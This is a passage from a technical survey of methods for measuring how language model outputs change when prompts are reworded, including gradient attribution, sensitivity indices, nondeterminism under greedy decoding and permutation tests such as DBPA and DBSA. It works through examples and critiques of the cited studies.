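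The obvious way to do this is to take the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after a small change. But this gives zero for every token. The divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so the unchanged prompt is at its minimum, where the slope is zero. What differs between tokens is how steeply the divergence curves upwards. With two possible tokens, a small change δ in one logit produces a divergence of about

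$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

At p = 0.5, a change of 0.1 gives 0.00125, and a change of 0.2 gives four times as much.

A real model computes its logits by multiplying a final list of numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed matrix W. The curvature with respect to the hidden state is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W$$

Here p is the list of all next-token probabilities. The software uses F to find the direction u in which a small move of the hidden state changes the distribution most. A token's score is how far a small change to its embedding could push the hidden state in that direction. The scoring takes only one backward pass, because the software computes F directly from the logits. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the results only slightly. For the difficult phrase in Dante, the method spread the importance over several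 source words.

Liu and colleagues included their own methods in the comparison of integrated gradients and gradient times input described earlier. Their best method, Fisher Scope, was significantly better than the best competitor in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and significantly worse in one. This is surprising because the test measures the log-probability of the correct token, which Fisher Scope is not given. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that change the whole distribution are also the ones that its likely predictions depend on. However, in the 11 combinations where Fisher Scope had the better average, its lead was modest, between 0.02 and 0.11 on scores that were mostly between 1 and 2 in absolute value.

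A Fisher Scope score measures the size of a change in the model's predictions but doesn't show which tokens became more likely. It also doesn't account for meaning, so a shift in probability from "big" to "large" counts as much as an equal shift from "black" to "white".

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, measure the divergence for larger changes that should preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases and synonyms. They average it over many such changes x′ and subtract the model's uncertainty:

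$$\text{SUA}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\big] - \lambda H(x)$$

D is a divergence, H is the entropy, which is large when the model spreads its probability over many outputs, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.98, and a harmless rewording lowers this to 0.70. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, the divergence is 0.28, the entropy is 0.10 and the score is 0.18. If the rewording instead lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.40, the divergence is 0.08, the entropy is 0.67 and the score is −0.59. A positive score indicates that the model is confident but its output changes easily when the prompt is reworded. The score applies to the whole prompt and doesn't measure the importance of individual words.

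The definition is more useful than the theory built on it. Hiremath and Hiremath claim that the score bounds the harm from the worst possible rewording, but their proof replaces the largest divergence with the average one, which can be much smaller. They also don't name the models or datasets in their experiments, so their results are hard to assess.

Their experiments cover tasks with short lists of possible labels, and they acknowledge that open-ended text would require a divergence between sequences of tokens. A single next-token distribution is not enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of whole answers is a sum over all the steps:

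$$D(P_x \,\|\, P_{x'}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P_x}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

P with a prompt as its subscript is the distribution of answers to that prompt, and each term is an average over the ways an answer might begin. An analyst who looks at one step after one beginning sees only a small part of this sum. If a changed word makes the model open with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" and then give the same advice, the divergence at the first step is large but is a poor guide to the rest of the answer.

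### Following influence through generated text

Scores that go only to the prompt usually leave out the influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover it with a method called CAGE. They start with any method that scores the effect of earlier tokens on the next one and apply it to every generated token. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that each generated token has shares that add up to 1. A share that belongs to another generated token then passes back to whatever that token depended on:

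$$C_{t,i} = A_{t,i} + \sum_{j} A_{t,j}\, C_{j,i}$$

C is the total influence of prompt token i on generated token t, A is the direct share, and j runs over the generated tokens before t.

Suppose the direct shares for "noir" are 0.5 for "black", 0.1 for "French" and 0.4 for the generated word "Le". The shares for "Le" are 0.8 for "French" and 0.2 for "The". CAGE gives "French" 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.42, "black" 0.5 and "The" 0.08. The usual approach discards the 0.4 for "Le" and leaves "French" with 0.1.

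*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes two related methods. In machine translation, ALTI+ traces contributions from both the source sentence and the words already generated. FlashTrace follows importance through generated tokens for a limited number of steps.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, scoring sentences instead of tokens. One dataset contained arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones. They measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received roughly equal shares of the importance. A sentence counted if its share was between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get if the relevant sentences split the importance equally. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With single removals on Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.262 to 0.437.

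These coverage results are weak evidence, because the measure rewards spreading importance evenly. In a problem with five relevant and five irrelevant sentences, an equal split among the relevant ones is 0.2 each, so any share from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as correct. A useless method that gives all ten sentences 0.1 would get a perfect 1, while the best coverage that Walker and Ewetz report is 0.635. Passing importance back through the answer may simply spread it more evenly.

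The deletion tests are more convincing. Walker and Ewetz removed the highest-scoring sentences first and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than the usual approach in all 120 comparisons. The average gain was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets, one with questions that require combining several facts and the other with lists of facts to repeat.

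CAGE rests on strong assumptions, and Walker and Ewetz present it as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not as a description of the network's computation. Setting negative scores to zero hides any word that counted against the output. Making the shares add up to 1 gives every token the same total, whether it depends heavily on the prompt or hardly at all. Walker and Ewetz say that relaxing these rules consistently made the results worse, but in their own figures one underlying method improved slightly without the second rule, from 0.351 to 0.346 on a deletion test where lower is better.

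Passing shares back in proportion is also questionable. Suppose a model writes "Tom has 12 apples" and later uses only the 12. CAGE passes importance back to everything that led to the sentence, including the words responsible for "Tom" and "apples", even though the final answer might not depend on those words. CAGE multiplies shares it measured with the original answer held in place, so its 0.42 for "French" does not predict what would happen without that word. To find that out, the analyst has to remove "French" and let the model write a new answer.

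## Comparing generated answers when the output is random

If the analyst removes "French" from the translation prompt and has the model generate a new answer, the analyst has two texts to compare instead of two numbers. People who use a model through an API often have to compare texts because the API returns only text. They need a measure of how much two texts differ, and they need to know how much two answers to the same prompt differ by chance.

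### Word overlap, embeddings and log-probabilities

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of two answers that make the same medical recommendation: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Some measures would count these answers as different, and others would not.

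BLEU, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, count the words and phrases that two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words. The two sentences share three of their five words, so they score 0.60, where 1 means identical. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and the sentences share two of four. BLEU combines the matches for phrases of one to four words into a kind of average, which is zero if any of the four lengths has no match. The sentences share no four-word phrase, so the basic version of BLEU gives them 0.

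Comparing the first sentence with its opposite, "Targeted radiation therapy is not suggested", gives higher scores on all three measures:

| Measure | Same advice, reworded | Opposite advice |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.54 |

Measures based on embeddings are meant to compare meanings instead. In one method, a separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, and the analyst computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities, so "suggest" can match "suggested". Both methods should rate the two recommendations as close, but they may do the same for a sentence and its negation, since the two share a topic and nearly all their words.

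The choice of embedding model matters too. Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a nurse" before a medical question and tested whether the sampled answers shifted. The nurse instruction produced a statistically significant shift when measured with BLEU, but not with embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002. They caution against BLEU and ROUGE because these compare wording. However, all four medical roles produced significant shifts with three other embedding models. "Act as a child" produced the largest shift with every embedding model, so the measures agree better about large changes than about small ones.

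An analyst who can see probabilities can instead measure the change in the original answer's log-probability, as in the earlier sections, but this measure covers only one exact wording. Suppose the original prompt gives one wording of an answer a probability of 0.3 and another wording of the same answer 0.1, and a changed prompt swaps these probabilities. The log-probability of the first wording falls by 1.10, although the two wordings together still have a probability of 0.4. The measure can also miss a real change, because the original answer's probability might stay at 0.3 while the model's other answers move from recommending surgery to recommending no treatment.

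### One answer from each prompt

Suppose the analyst has solved the comparison problem and can sort every answer into one of two types. Answer A recommends radiation and answer B recommends surgery. The original prompt yields A 60% of the time and B 40%. A changed prompt yields 70% and 30%. The chance that two answers to the original prompt differ is

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

and the chance that an answer to the original differs from an answer to the changed prompt is

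$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.46$$

An analyst who runs each prompt once and reports an effect if the answers differ would report an effect 48% of the time for a change that does nothing, and 46% of the time for this change, which does something. Whether the two answers differ is therefore no evidence for or against a shift.

Collecting many such pairs would eventually help, but slowly. Two answers to the changed prompt differ 42% of the time, so the average rate of disagreement within a prompt is 45%, only one point below the rate between prompts. It is much better to count how often each prompt yields A. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers needed from each prompt:

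$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3\big)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the prompts have the same effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects the shift 80% of the time. So the analyst needs about 350 answers per prompt, or 700 in total. With 100 answers per prompt, the chance of detecting the shift is about one in three.

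The number of answers needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size. A shift from 60% to 80% takes about 80 answers per prompt, while one from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500. At 350 answers per prompt, scoring every word of a 50-word prompt by removing it would take almost 18,000 answers across the original and the 50 shortened prompts. Using the same random draws for both prompts in a comparison can reduce the number needed.

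Real answers rarely fall into two types, so analysts often need tests that compare whole samples of texts. If the model answers only "Yes" or "No" and the API reports the probability of each, the analyst can use those probabilities directly without sampling.

### Why temperature zero doesn't settle the matter

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling. The software then uses greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest logit at every step. In exact arithmetic, the same prompt would always give the same answer.

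Computers round their results, however, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of the additions would change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics card always gives exactly the same result. Its explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), is that the main cause is variation in the server's load, which changes the batch size (the number of requests processed together). A different batch size can change the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that even if the server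 is deterministic given its whole batch, each user can still see answers vary because of other users' requests.

Answers to the same prompt can vary considerably. In *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, msuiche reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks and saw accuracy vary by up to 15%. The effect of processing several prompts together can also be erratic. In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an answer from Qwen3-8B changed at token 58 when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together, but not with 32 or 128 copies.

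Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics cards and in batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers had one of about 9,000 tokens. For two models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation in accuracy was below 2 points. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the accuracy of all four models on this test was essentially constant.

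Answers diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After that token, each run was continuing a different text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that run-to-run variation is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. We would expect this from the slope p(1 − p) in the earlier sections.

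Engineers can make a server's answers reproducible, but doing so slows the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for one such system. The server's operator decides whether to accept the slowdown, and an API customer may not even be able to choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't offer the setting.

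Even if greedy decoding were perfectly reproducible, a single answer wouldn't show how close the alternatives were. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, which differ in their first token. If the probability of A rises from 60% to 70%, greedy decoding gives A both times and the analyst sees no effect. If it falls from 51% to 49%, the answer switches from A to B, and a shift of two percentage points looks like a complete reversal. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above zero and reporting error bars, if there is enough computing power.

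### Summarising many rewordings in one index

A prompt-sensitivity index measures how much a model's output varies across many versions of a prompt that should all mean the same thing. It describes a model on a task and doesn't score individual words.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents FormatSpread, a method that changes only a prompt's layout, such as the capital letters in "Passage:" or the symbol between the passage and the answer. The spread is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. Testing every format on every question would take too many runs, so an algorithm concentrates first on the formats that look best and then on those that look worst.

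Sclar and colleagues found a spread across prompt formats of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, although the median over models and tasks was 7.5. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 over 320 formats. These models are old. The spread also depends on how many formats the analyst tries, because adding a format can widen the true range but cannot narrow it.

A spread can miss large changes on individual questions. If a model answers only the first half of a test correctly with one prompt and only the second half with another, its accuracy is 50% both times and the spread is zero, even though the result changes on every question. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore compare prompts one question at a time. Their PromptSensiScore is the average difference in score over all pairs of prompts for a question, averaged over the questions. It would be 1 for the test above. If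 a model answers a question correctly with 9 of 12 prompts, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, and the question scores 0.41.

Random variation in sampled answers inflates this index. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time, whatever the wording, would get an expected score of 0.48, the same as in the radiation example. Zhuo and colleagues used greedy decoding, which avoids most of this noise but has the drawbacks described above. They also found that models were less sensitive to wording when they were more confident in their answers. Greedy decoding would produce some of that pattern by itself, because the probability of a confident answer has to drop more before another answer becomes the most likely.

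Neither index notices if a model replaces one wrong answer with another. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, raise this objection to measures based on accuracy and use log-probabilities instead. For N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, let y_j be the model's answer to version j and L_j its length in tokens. The sensitivity is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \log p(y_j \mid x_i) - \log p(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

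Each term measures how much the probability of an answer changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. Dividing by the answer's length keeps long answers from dominating. POSIX, the index for a whole dataset, averages ψ over the dataset's prompts.

One version of the radiation prompt might give "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" a probability of 0.3 and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" 0.1, and a second version might reverse these probabilities. If each version produces its more likely wording and each word is one token, both terms are log(3)/5, so ψ is 0.22. The index counts this as sensitivity although the recommendation is the same. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. They intend the index to reflect changes in the model's confidence even when the text of the answer doesn't change.

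In their 2024 results, changing the prompt template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions. Llama-3-8B scored 1.1 for template changes, meaning the probability per token changed by a factor of about three, compared with 0.11 for paraphrases. For open-ended requests, paraphrasing usually had the largest effect. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were not reliably less sensitive, but adding even one worked example to the prompt nearly always reduced sensitivity.

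Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, reach a more favourable conclusion about size and training. They split a model's output score into interactions between parts of the prompt, similar to the interaction terms described earlier, and measure how these change after a slight rewording. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, after supervised fine-tuning and with worked examples. It was also lower in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than in mixture-of-experts models. These reductions came mainly from interactions between a few parts of the prompt. The disagreement doesn't show that either result is wrong, since the two indices measure different quantities on different models.

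### How much comes from rigid scoring

A model can look sensitive because the scoring method misses correct answers given in an unexpected form. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options immediately after the prompt. If one version of the prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the first position may have little to do with the option it would eventually name.

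*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring answers from seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. One used conventional rules, and the other used a language model as judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rules ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

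Model rankings also became more stable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge gave almost the same results. The two methods hardly differed on mathematics problems, where the conventional rules already recognised equivalent expressions. This suggests that careful rules can work as well as a judge.

The criticism is relevant to older results such as FormatSpread's. Sclar and colleagues also got their main figures by ranking the answer options by probability, and the spreads were even larger when they checked the start of the generated text instead. It is unknown how much of the 76-point gap would remain with a better scoring method, because Hua and colleagues tested newer models with different prompts.

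Hua and colleagues conclude that the way researchers score answers may explain more of the reported sensitivity than any weakness in the models. Their tests support this well for average accuracy, but less well for individual questions. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, and changed under at least one template for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the verdict was the same under every template for only 52%. Average accuracy can hide these changes because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The changes would give a PromptSensiScore between 0.05 and 0.15, and Zhuo and colleagues generally call a model highly robust if it scores below 0.1.

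*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found that, among 132,000 prompt variants, those with high performance also had low variance. Where scores have a maximum, part of this pattern is unavoidable, because the scores of a prompt that nearly always gets full marks can't vary much.

### Swapping words to look for bias

Auditors also change words that should make no difference to the answer. DisCo, an early probe for models that fill in blanks, puts names into templates such as "Maria likes to ___" and checks whether the model's suggestions differ between women's and men's names. Tests of counterfactual fairness measure how a prediction changes when a sensitive attribute, such as gender or religion, is changed. If a classifier gives "My neighbour is Christian" a toxicity score of 0.10 and "My neighbour is Muslim" 0.35, the gap of 0.25 is the measure of unfairness.

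The auditor must first decide which swaps should not affect the answer. Changing "woman" to "man" in a question about medicines during pregnancy, for example, should affect it. Rauba and colleagues note that the counterfactual approach relies on human labels and on assumptions about where such exceptions are likely to occur.

A classifier gives the same score each time, up to rounding, so one swap gives a clear result. Generated advice has the 60/40 problem again. If an auditor asks a legal question once about John and once about Maria, the answers may well differ even if the name has no influence. Averaging over many different questions helps. If the model is 10 percentage points more likely to call Maria liable than John, and the questions otherwise resemble the radiation example, asking about 350 questions once for each name should usually reveal the difference. This measures the average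 effect across the questions, so to find out whether the name matters in one particular request, the auditor has to send that request many times.

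## Statistical tests on whole output distributions

Suppose an auditor asks a model a legal question about John 40 times and the same question about Maria 40 times. The 80 answers will probably all differ in wording, so the auditor can't just count how often each one occurs, as was possible when every answer recommended either radiation or surgery. The auditor has to turn the texts into numbers, measure how far apart the two samples are, and find out how large that distance would be if the name had no influence.

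### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues combine these steps in distribution-based perturbation analysis, or DBPA, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The user needs black-box access, meaning the ability to send prompts and read answers, and a separate model that computes sentence embeddings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
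2. Embed every answer and compute cosine similarities. The similarities between pairs of original answers form a set, P0. The similarities between an original answer and an answer to the changed prompt form another set, P1.
3. Measure how much P0 and P1 differ. This number is the effect size.
4. Shuffle the 2k answers between the two prompts many times and repeat the measurement, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

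With 40 answers per prompt, P0 contains 780 similarities and P1 contains 1,600. P0 shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If the change has no effect, the similarities in P1 should have the same distribution as those in P0.

Step 3 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

$$\text{JSD}(P_0, P_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(P_1 \,\|\, M)$$

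With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. Cosine similarities are rarely exactly equal, so the raw values in P0 and P1 would nearly always give a divergence close to 1. The software therefore has to group the values into bins first, and the effect size depends partly on the bin width.

A tiny example shows how the shuffling works. Suppose k is 3, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The original prompt gives A, A, A and the changed prompt gives A, B, B. All three pairs in P0 match, but only three of the nine pairs in P1 do, and the divergence is 0.46. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six answers as the "original" group. Four of them choose three As and give 0.46 again. Twelve choose two As and one B and give 0.04, and the other four choose one A and both Bs and give 0.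 A divergence as large as the real one therefore turns up in 4 of the 20 groupings, so the p-value is 0.20. With realistic samples there are too many groupings to list, and the software tries a random selection of them:

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

B is the number of shuffles and c is the number that give a divergence at least as large as the real one.

In their 2024 preprint, Rauba and colleagues assumed that the similarities themselves could be shuffled. But each original answer appears in 39 similarities in P0 and 40 in P1, so one odd answer affects all 79. Shuffling similarities treats 80 texts as 2,380 separate observations, which can make a chance difference look like a real effect. The published version avoids this problem by shuffling the answers. Its p-values are valid for any embedding model, meaning that false alarms stay at the chosen rate, though a poor embedding model makes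 real changes harder to find.

### Roles, patients and rival models

The main case study for DBPA is the test, mentioned earlier, of role instructions such as "Act as a nurse". Rauba and colleagues expected four medical roles (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor) not to change the answers. They expected the other four roles (comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for the AI conference NeurIPS) to change them. The table shows how many roles had a significant effect at the 5% level.

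| Model | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly followed the expected pattern: the medical roles had no significant effect, while the other roles had a significant effect in five of eight tests. Gemma-2-9B showed the reverse. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as GPT-3.5, which doesn't fit Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models are less robust. Even "Act as a child" had no significant effect on the outputs of Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt. These models may not have followed the instruction, or the test may have missed a change in their outputs, and neither would show robustness.

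The effect sizes are hard to interpret without knowing the typical divergence between shuffled answers. Two finite samples nearly always differ a little, so the divergence is above zero even when the prompts have the same effect. In this study, values between 0.12 and 0.28 were often not significant. For the nurse role, an effect size of 0.24 was significant for Gemma-2-9B but not for Mistral-7B.

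The lack of a significant effect for the medical roles may also be due more to the test than to the models. With the other embedding models mentioned earlier, GPT-3.5's answers shifted significantly for all four of these roles. When Rauba and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with energy distance, explained below, they again found significant shifts for all eight roles, compared with only two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They describe the significance results as fairly consistent across distance measures, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

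Longer prompts seemed to make effects harder to detect. With prompts of 200 tokens, five of the eight roles had a significant effect, and with 800 or 900 tokens none did. The decline was uneven, though. At 600 tokens, three of the four medical roles had a significant effect, and the medical practitioner's effect size of 0.45 was the largest in the experiment. A short instruction may have less influence in a long prompt, or the answers may vary more and hide an influence of the same size, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

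Another case study used prompts that described patients and asked for advice on cardiovascular disease under the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Some edits, such as a new name for the patient, should not affect the advice, while others changed the patient's cholesterol or diabetes status enough to alter the risk category and should therefore change it. Rauba and colleagues measured the probability that a medically relevant edit gets a lower p-value than an irrelevant one, where 0.5 is chance. They report 0.65 for Mistral-7B, 0.56 for Phi-3-mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt.

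If the threshold allows false alarms for 5% of the irrelevant edits, the test detects 23% of the relevant ones for Mistral-7B, 15% for SmolLM-135M and 4% for GPT-3.5. Flagging edits at random would detect 5%. Rauba and colleagues suggest using such figures to choose a model, but it would be very surprising if SmolLM-135M, with 135 million parameters, gave better medical advice than GPT-3.5. The test may miss relevant edits because the answers, judging by the samples in the paper, consist mostly of general advice about smoking, diet and regular monitoring. A different risk category might alter one sentence about statins and hardly change the embedding of the whole answer.

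DBPA can also compare two models on the same prompt. With GPT-4 as the reference, only Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M differed significantly, both with p-values of 0.02. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, had a p-value of 0.10, and MagicPrompt, which writes prompts for image generators, had one of 0.37. Neither model is likely to answer like GPT-4, so the test probably lacked power. Each p-value is an average over five runs, and some varied widely between runs. The averages match the preprint's to two decimals, although the preprint described a different way of shuffling. Either the preprint's code already shuffled whole answers, or nobody recomputed the figures for the published version.

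### A complete change that DBPA misses

Suppose the original prompt gives A or B equally often, the changed prompt always gives A, and similarity is again 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original answer and a changed one, because the changed answer is always A. P0 and P1 are therefore the same, and with large samples DBPA's effect size approaches zero, even though the changed prompt never gives B.

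More generally, if the original prompt gives A with probability p and the changed one gives it with probability q, the rate of matches in P1 minus the rate in P0 is

$$(q - p)(2p - 1)$$

This is zero when p is one half, whatever q is. The same problem can occur with more than two answers. If the original prompt gives ten answers equally often and the changed prompt gives only one of them, the match rate is one in ten in both sets.

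In small samples the divergence won't be exactly zero. In the 50/50 example, by a rough calculation, the permutation test would reject about one time in five, because the original sample will usually contain slightly more of one answer than the other. But drawing more answers wouldn't raise this rate, whereas a good test detects a real change almost every time once the samples are large enough.

The result also depends on which prompt the analyst treats as the original. If the original is the prompt that always gives A, all pairs in P0 match and half of those in P1 do, so the divergence is 0.31. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric in P0 and P1, but the two sets treat the prompts differently because DBPA doesn't measure how similar the changed answers are to each other, which is what changed in this example.

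Energy distance includes the missing comparison. For samples X and Y of sizes n and m, with d as the distance between two answers, it is

$$E(X, Y) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} d(x_i, y_j) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} d(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

The energy distance is twice the average distance between the two samples, minus the average distance within each sample. Let the distance d be 1 minus the similarity. In the 50/50 example, the average distance is 0.5 between the samples, 0.5 within the original answers and 0 within the changed ones, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. With two possible answers, it equals 2(p − q)², where p and q are the rates at which the two prompts give A, so it is zero only if those rates are equal.

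### Scoring every word with DBSA

Rauba and colleagues published a related method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), at AISTATS the same year. It applies energy distance to one word at a time. GPT-4 suggests a few synonyms as the word's nearest neighbours. For each synonym, the software draws 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the prompt with the synonym in place, embeds them, and computes the energy distance and a p-value from 500 shuffles. It then averages both numbers over the synonyms and every occurrence of the word. The method produces a heat map of the prompt and needs no access to the model's internals. Since swapping in near synonyms tests wording more than meaning, as explained earlier, a low score doesn't show that a word's meaning has no effect on the output.

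The formula in the DBSA paper uses similarities where the code uses distances. This reverses the sign, so the 50/50 example would score −0.5. An implementation needs the distance form above to get the right sign.

A less obvious problem is that the code measures d by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. With each embedding scaled to length 1, the formula then simplifies to

$$E(X, Y) = \lVert \bar{x} - \bar{y} \rVert^2$$

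where the bars mark the average embedding of each sample. So with cosine distance the test compares only averages. Suppose embeddings had three numbers, and the original answers were split evenly between (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), while the changed answers were split between (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). No changed answer resembles an original one closely, but both averages are (0.6, 0, 0) and the energy distance is zero.

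DBPA would easily detect this change, because its P0 contains only the similarities 1 and −0.28, while every similarity in P1 is 0.36. The two methods therefore miss different kinds of change. Energy distance with straight-line distance, which Rauba and colleagues also tried, misses neither kind, because it is zero only when the distributions of embeddings are identical. In this example it is about 0.66.

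The two illustrations in the DBSA paper show how easily a heat map can seem to confirm what people already believe. In a contract between two companies, words such as "agreement" and "California" scored highest, which Rauba and colleagues take as support for the model's behaviour. For a description of a patient with heart failure, they list the five highest-scoring words, none of them significant, and conclude that the model is stable and that the highlighted words were expected. Because the software scales the colours to the scores in each prompt, some word is always the darkest, even when no score is significant and the ranking may be mostly noise.

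The rank correlation between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's word scores was 0.14. The highest between any two of the seven models was 0.44, for Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt. Rauba and colleagues treat the low correlations as evidence that different models depend on different words, but they report no correlation between repeated runs of the same model, so noise in the scores could be part of the explanation. If repeated runs had a correlation of only 0.2 for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the observed 0.14 would suggest a true correlation of about 0.7. If repeated runs had a correlation of 0.9, it would suggest about 0.16. For a prompt with 50 to 60 different words, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.13 in either direction.

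Rauba and colleagues varied the number of sampled answers, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stabilized as the samples grew. This supports their estimate of the correlation, but it doesn't show how repeatable either model's ranking is. Scoring the same prompt twice, with newly sampled answers each time, would show that.

### Dividing by the size of the change

The definition of sensitivity given earlier divides by the size of the change to the word, but DBSA's algorithm omits this step, which can alter the ranking. Suppose a neighbour of "governed" lies 0.1 away in embedding space and produces an energy distance of 0.02, while the nearest substitute for "California" lies 0.4 away and produces 0.04. The algorithm ranks "California" first, but after division the scores are 0.2 for "governed" and 0.1 for "California". Names and numbers have few real synonyms, so the algorithm may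 tend to rank them too high.

Dividing the energy distance by the size of the change wouldn't match the definition either. If a small change of size δ shifts the probability of an answer by cδ, the energy distance is 2c²δ². Dividing by δ leaves 2c²δ, which goes to zero as the change shrinks, so every word would have a sensitivity of zero in the limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same problem at an unchanged prompt. Taking the square root of the energy distance before dividing gives a limit that depends on the word.

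### Many words and many tests

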